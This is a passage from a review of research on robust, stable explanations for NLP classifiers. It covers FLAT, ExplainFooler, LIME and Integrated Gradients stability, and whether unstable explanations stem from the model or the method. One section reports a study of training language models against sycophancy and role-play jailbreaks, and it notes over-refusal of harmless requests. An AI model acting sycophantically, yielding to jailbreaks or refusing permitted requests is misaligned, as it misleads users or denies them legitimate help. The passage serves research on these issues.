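A developer can also train a model on the words that people consider evidence for a label. Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) combined this with adversarial training in a method called AT-BMC, described in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*. The model learns to predict the label and mark the evidence. It also trains on texts in which names, places and numbers outside the evidence have been changed, and on slightly altered embeddings.

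On 100 film reviews, AT-BMC raised BERT's after-attack accuracy from 1% to 22% under TextFooler and from 3% to 38% under PWWS. Adversarial training also helped the model find the words that people had marked as evidence, raising its F1 score for overlap with those words from 47.7 to 50.6.

This suggests that robustness and good explanations can support each other, but the evidence marked by people probably contributed little to the robustness. An earlier model that learned from marked evidence without adversarial training scored only 9% under TextFooler and 4% under PWWS. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the marked evidence stayed the same under attack, so their results don't test Chen and Ji's main claim.

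*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) found that training on human evidence did not help on three other datasets. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, an attack inserted a misleading sentence at the start of each passage. Accuracy fell by 5.3 points for a model trained on human evidence and by 4.8 points for a similar model trained without it. The model trained on human evidence selected the inserted sentence as evidence 89% of the time, compared with 56% for the other model. It had become better at finding relevant sentences, and the inserted sentence looked relevant.

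### Consistent outputs or consistent internals

Work on large language models that did not grow out of FLAT has raised a similar question. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) wanted models to ignore parts of a prompt that should not affect the answer. In sycophancy, a user's stated opinion sways the model towards a wrong answer. In a jailbreak, extra text such as a role-playing scenario gets the model to fulfil a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

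Irpan and colleagues paired each clean prompt with a version containing such text and compared two ways of training on the pairs. Output training teaches the model to answer the altered prompt as it answered the clean one. Activation training brings the model's activations on the altered prompt, the numbers it computes internally, closer to those for the clean prompt.

Output training and activation training did about equally well against sycophancy, but output training did far better against jailbreaks. Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 5.7% of the time after output training and 38.1% after activation training. Using both together gave 6.6%, no better than output training alone.

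Irpan and colleagues also tracked the activations of a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, during training against sycophancy. Output training moved its activations for the clean and altered prompts further apart, even though its answers became more consistent. This supports Chen and Ji's point that matching outputs do not imply matching processes. But it also shows that a model can become more robust while its internal processing becomes less consistent, which is evidence against the idea that robustness requires internal consistency.

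The parallel is loose, because activations are not word scores and can differ in ways unrelated to the reasons for an answer. Activation training may also have produced too little consistency to show its full effect. Copying the clean prompt's activations directly into Gemma 2 2B raised the rate at which it avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%, while activation training raised it only to 64%.

Gemini also answered fewer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones after output training (75.5%) than after activation training (88.3%). Part of output training's success against jailbreaks may therefore have come from refusing more of anything that looked suspicious.

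## When an explanation changes, is the model or the explanation method at fault?

Chen and Ji treat a change in word scores as a change in the model's reasons. But the scores come from a method such as Integrated Gradients or LIME, and the method may be wrong. They call this problem "beyond the scope of this paper".

Their argument still depends on it. When an attacker replaced "clever", model B's top-scoring word became "cinema". The model may have started relying on a neutral word, or it may have treated the substitute as praise while Integrated Gradients credited the wrong word. In the second case, model B has no fault for FLAT to correct. The opposite error is also possible. A method that scored words by their position in the sentence would give identical scores before and after every swap, even if the model had started relying on different words.

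Comparing two models with the same explanation method helps, because an error that affects both equally cancels out. But the method may work better on one model than on the other.

### Changing the explanation but not the label

A year before FLAT appeared, Chen and Ji helped show how easily explanations change. In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) built an attack called ExplainFooler, which searches for near-synonyms much as TextFooler does.

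ExplainFooler discards any substitute word that changes the predicted label, computes an explanation for each remaining text, and keeps the text whose explanation is furthest from the original explanation. It continues until it has changed half the words.

Sinha and colleagues measured the distance between explanations in two ways. One is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of scores. The other compares their centres of gravity:

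$$\text{LOM}(I) = \frac{\sum_t t\, I_t}{\sum_t I_t}$$

Here I_t is the score of the word at position t. If the scores move from the start of a sentence to its end, the centre moves too. Other changes may not move the centre, since very different sets of scores can have the same one.

The table gives Spearman rank correlations for 500 SST-2 sentences, using Integrated Gradients and the straight-line distance. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The figures in brackets are for texts chosen at random from the permitted substitutions.

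| Words changed | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Adversarially trained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.64 (0.81) | 0.53 (0.73) |
| 20–30% | 0.42 (0.59) | 0.51 (0.60) | 0.30 (0.42) |
| 40–50% | 0.31 (0.47) | 0.42 (0.48) | 0.14 (0.36) |

In an SST-2 sentence of average length, "under 10%" means a single word. Even a randomly chosen swap changed the ranking noticeably, and using the search to choose the swap roughly doubled the change for DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Random variation in the explanation method can't account for this, because Integrated Gradients gives the same scores every time for the same model and text.

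To test whether the model or the explanation method was responsible, Sinha and colleagues chose models of differing robustness. The adversarially trained BERT did worst, though it should have done well if fragile models cause fragile explanations. The gap was wider on AG News, where its correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.81 for DistilBERT and 0.73 for RoBERTa.

But they don't report the same figures for an ordinary BERT, so the low figures may come from BERT itself and not from adversarial training. The training also may not have made BERT much more robust. In Chen and Ji's later tests, the same kind of training against TextFooler barely helped BERT on SST-2.

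In one example, the model's behavior seems to have changed along with the explanation. ExplainFooler turned "a sometimes tedious film" into "a occasionally exasperating flick" by swapping three words. The label stayed negative, but the model's confidence in it fell from 98% to 57%, so a different explanation is not surprising. RoBERTa's results are harder to explain this way, because its explanations changed a good deal after four swaps even though its average confidence stayed at 98%.

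### Perhaps the reasons really did change

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, used ExplainFooler as an example of a mistake in testing explanation methods. They argued that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, because a classifier with two labels would repeat its label half the time even if it reasoned at random. If a word swap changes the model's reasoning, a faithful explanation should change too.

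To show that this happens, they needed a model whose evidence they could see without using an explanation method. They built one from an extractor, which selects about 20% of the words in an SST-2 sentence, and a classifier, which chooses the label from those words alone. They adapted TextFooler to keep the label the same while making the selected words as different as possible, counting synonyms as the same word.

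For 31.8% of the sentences, the attack found a version with 10% of the words changed for which the model selected none of the original evidence. When the attack changed 20% of the words, the figure rose to 50.5%.

This is arguably better support for Chen and Ji's premise than their own examples. The model kept its label while switching to entirely different evidence, and this was visible without an explanation method. But the extractor picks only about four words from a typical sentence and must keep or drop each word completely, so a slight change in how it weighs words can replace one with another. BERT has no such cut-off, so the experiment shows that ExplainFooler's results could have come from the models, but not that they did.

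Ju and colleagues suggest leaving out predictions made with low confidence, which would remove cases like the "exasperating flick". They also suggest testing explanation methods on models that resist attack, for example after adversarial training. This second suggestion is circular because it requires a model known to reason consistently, and Chen and Ji use explanation methods to find out whether a model does. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't solve the problem if, as Chen and Ji argue, it can correct a model's labels without making its reasons consistent.

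### Can a researcher check the method some other way?

Human judgment is an unreliable test of an explanation, because a model can base its answers on patterns that no person would accept as reasons. Ju and colleagues trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage. When they removed the questions, it gave the same answer 64.0% of the time. A faithful explanation of those answers might give the question little weight, which would look wrong to a human reader.

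Another option is a deletion test, like the one that Chen and Ji used for VMASK. Ju and colleagues compared three methods in this way and could make any of them win by changing how they altered the text:

- Deleting the important words favoured leave-one-out, which scores a word by deleting it.
- Replacing them with words that BERT considered likely favoured a method that scores a word by making such replacements.
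- Covering the unimportant words with blank tokens favoured HEDGE, which also uses blank tokens. Chen and Ji had developed HEDGE with a colleague.

Each test of an explanation method partly measures how closely the method resembles the test, so it is hard to show that a method is reliable before using it to judge models.

### Adding noise to the model's output

Tang and colleagues tried to test the explanation method separately from the model. Changing the input affects both, so they left the text alone and added random noise to the probabilities that the model gave for each label. If the explanations still changed, the explanation method would be at fault.

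They tested LIME and two methods based on Shapley values, Kernel Shapley and Sample Shapley, which estimate a word's average contribution across many combinations of the other words. They applied these methods to a CNN, an LSTM and BERT on the four datasets that Chen and Ji used for FLAT. For comparison, they also added noise to the word embeddings.

Noise in the embeddings made the explanations less similar, and stronger noise had a greater effect. Noise in the output probabilities did not change Kendall's tau or the overlap among the top five words, even at the highest noise level. Tang and colleagues concluded that the model was the more likely source of unstable explanations, including those found with ExplainFooler.

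The conclusion depends on how they drew the noise. LIME and the Shapley methods run the model on many shortened versions of a text and compare the results. For label k and shortened text z, the noisy probability is

$$\tilde P(k \mid z) = \frac{P(k \mid z) + \varepsilon_k}{1 + \sum_i \varepsilon_i}$$

The noise ε has a subscript for the label but none for the shortened text, and Tang and colleagues do not say whether they drew new noise for each shortened text. If they used one draw for all of them, the formula adds the same amount to every probability for a given label and divides every result by the same number.

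Suppose a model gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive, which drops to 0.3 without "great" and to 0.8 without "film". The drops are 0.6 and 0.1, so "great" matters six times as much as "film". Now suppose we add 0.2 to every positive probability, subtract 0.1 from every negative one, and divide the results by 1.1. The three positive probabilities become 1.00, 0.45 and 0.91. The drops are now about 0.55 and 0.09, so "great" still matters six times as much.

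The same thing happens with the methods Tang and colleagues tested. LIME's weighted sum normally includes a constant, which absorbs the added amount. Shapley values depend on differences between outputs, so the added amount cancels. As long as the divisor is positive, the ranking cannot change, so these methods would pass the test however badly they explained the model.

The test would be meaningful if fresh noise were drawn for each shortened text, but the results don't look as if it was. The noise had standard deviations from 0.5 to 1, on probabilities that run only from 0 to 1. Separate draws that large should have changed many rankings, especially among the minor words of a long review.

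Even shared noise should sometimes have changed the rankings, because a negative divisor reverses the order of the scores. With two labels and the strongest noise, this would happen about 24% of the time. That the rankings never changed therefore suggests something else kept them steady, such as ranking words by the absolute value of their scores.

Swapping a word also changes the shortened texts on which LIME runs the model. Many of these are broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, and the model may respond to them erratically even if it treats the full text the same before and after the swap. Adding fresh noise to the output cannot reveal this weakness, because it leaves the shortened texts unchanged.

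Tang and colleagues did not test Integrated Gradients, the main measure in the FLAT experiments. It would also have passed with shared noise, because adding a constant to an output and rescaling it multiplies every slope by the same factor.

### How stable is LIME's arithmetic?

Tang and colleagues' second argument applies only to LIME. LIME finds its word scores by solving a set of linear equations, roughly one for each shortened text. The condition number of this system limits how much larger an error in the probabilities can become in the scores. If the condition number is 7, a 1% error in the probabilities can cause an error of up to about 7% in the scores.

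They simulated 500 sets of equations for a 20-word text, each with 200 shortened versions. The condition number was between 5 and 6 in 392 cases and between 6 and 7 in the other 108, well below 30, which they took as the limit for a stable system. For texts of up to 40 words, most values were below 13.

This is reassuring for short texts, but IMDB reviews average 268 words. With 200 shortened versions, LIME has fewer equations than scores to find, so many sets of scores fit the equations. The result then depends on how LIME chooses among them, which the simulation left out. A condition number of 5 also would not keep a ranking fixed if the errors were separate and as large as the probabilities themselves, which is another reason to suspect the noise was shared.

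The evidence that the model is at fault is therefore weaker than Tang and colleagues suggest. Ju and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that the reasons behind a model's predictions change, but it does not rule out faults in the explanation methods.

### The same model with different explanation methods

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, used stability to judge explanation methods instead. They reasoned that a faithful method should not rank words very differently in two texts that the model treats as similar. Their search replaces words with synonyms to change the ranking as much as possible while keeping the model's score for the label nearly constant. This is stricter than keeping only the label the same, but a model can still produce the same score for different reasons.

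These are the rank correlations for BERT, where higher means more stable:

| Explanation method | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.850 | 0.798 | 0.843 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.761 |
| LIME | 0.458 | 0.002 | 0.115 |

The model is the same in each column, yet on Yelp the correlation ranges from about 0 to 0.8. The swaps differed between methods, but that doesn't account for the gap. If Integrated Gradients and LIME both identified the model's reasons correctly, they would rank the words alike in every text, and the search would find the same worst case for both. At least one of them must be adding error, or they must define a word's contribution differently.

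LIME is the explanation method most likely to be at fault, because it relies on random samples and can give different scores on a second run. This may also be why LIME's explanations were much less consistent than those from Integrated Gradients in the FLAT experiments.

Stability is a poor guide on its own. The plain gradient was the most stable of the three, but it measures sensitivity only at the input, the weakness that Integrated Gradients was designed to overcome. LIME did best when Yin and colleagues deleted each method's top-ranked words and measured the effect on BERT's prediction. On SST-2, it scored 0.562, compared with 0.420 for Integrated Gradients and 0.371 for the plain gradient.

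Yin and colleagues also proposed a measure called sensitivity. They take the words r that a method ranks highest and look for the smallest disturbance δ to those words' embeddings that changes the label y:

$$\epsilon_r = \min \|\delta_r\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(e(x) + \delta_r) \neq y$$

A small value means the method has found words that an attacker can easily use to change the prediction. This measure ties explanation closely to robustness and avoids broken sentences because it removes no words. For BERT on SST-2, the average was 0.853 for randomly chosen words, 0.711 for Integrated Gradients, 0.626 for LIME and 0.542 for VaPGD, a method that Yin and colleagues designed themselves.

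VaPGD scores words by how far a standard attack moves their embeddings, and Yin and colleagues used the same kind of attack to estimate sensitivity. VaPGD's lead on sensitivity is therefore open to Ju and colleagues' objection that methods do well on tests that resemble them. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that either the model or the explanation method could cause low stability, and that further analysis is needed to tell which.

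### The similarity measure can also mislead

A similarity measure can exaggerate a change in explanation, as Burger's example of the patient's sentence showed. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by attacking LIME's explanations of a DistilBERT model that matches symptoms to diagnoses. For one altered text, the similarity between the original and new explanations ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure.

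Under one common measure of overlap, 98% of attacks pushed similarity below 50%. When Burger and colleagues gave credit for synonyms, only 8% did.

This problem should not affect the FLAT or ExplainFooler results much. Chen and Ji count synonyms as the same word in their top-five measure, and Sinha and colleagues compare scores position by position, which matches each substitute with the word it replaced.

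### Separating the suspects in recent work

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) suggests a cleaner way to separate the model's effect from the method's, though it used numerical measurements rather than text. It compares Kernel Shapley feature rankings from 20 copies of a small network, each trained from a different random start. For 87% of feature pairs, the order flipped more than 10% of the time. As a control, the paper runs Kernel Shapley 20 times on one fixed network with different random samples. Differences between networks were about eight times as large as this sampling noise.

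That result supports attributing the change to the model, and the control could have given the opposite result. But the control tests only for random error in the explanation method, so a method that makes the same mistake on every run would also pass.

Recent studies of text often use a single explanation method and so cannot separate the model's faults from the method's. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) applies SHAP, a family of Shapley-based methods, to BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The paper's stability score fell after paraphrasing in all 12 comparisons, by 9% to 23%.

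The same limit applies to work on larger language models. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses its own method, RISE, and reports a rank correlation of 0.69 after prompts were paraphrased. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) compares the important words before and after small changes to ten prompts. The overlap was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1, all of which are now old models. The paper attributes these differences to the models, but another explanation method might have ranked the models differently.

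Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, found such a reversal in networks that classify chest X-rays. They measured how much each network's heat maps from before and after further training overlapped, where 1 would mean that the highlighted area had not changed. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks had classified correctly both times.

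| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network when measured with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim about stability should name the explanation method or hold across several. ResNet50V2 is the least stable with both methods, however, which suggests that some differences between models remain when the method changes.

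FLAT's main result on consistency meets this standard better than most because it held with both Integrated Gradients and LIME. The two methods could still be wrong in the same way, so their agreement isn't proof. Running FLAT on a model like Ju and colleagues' extractor would be a stronger test, because anyone can see which words reached the classifier.
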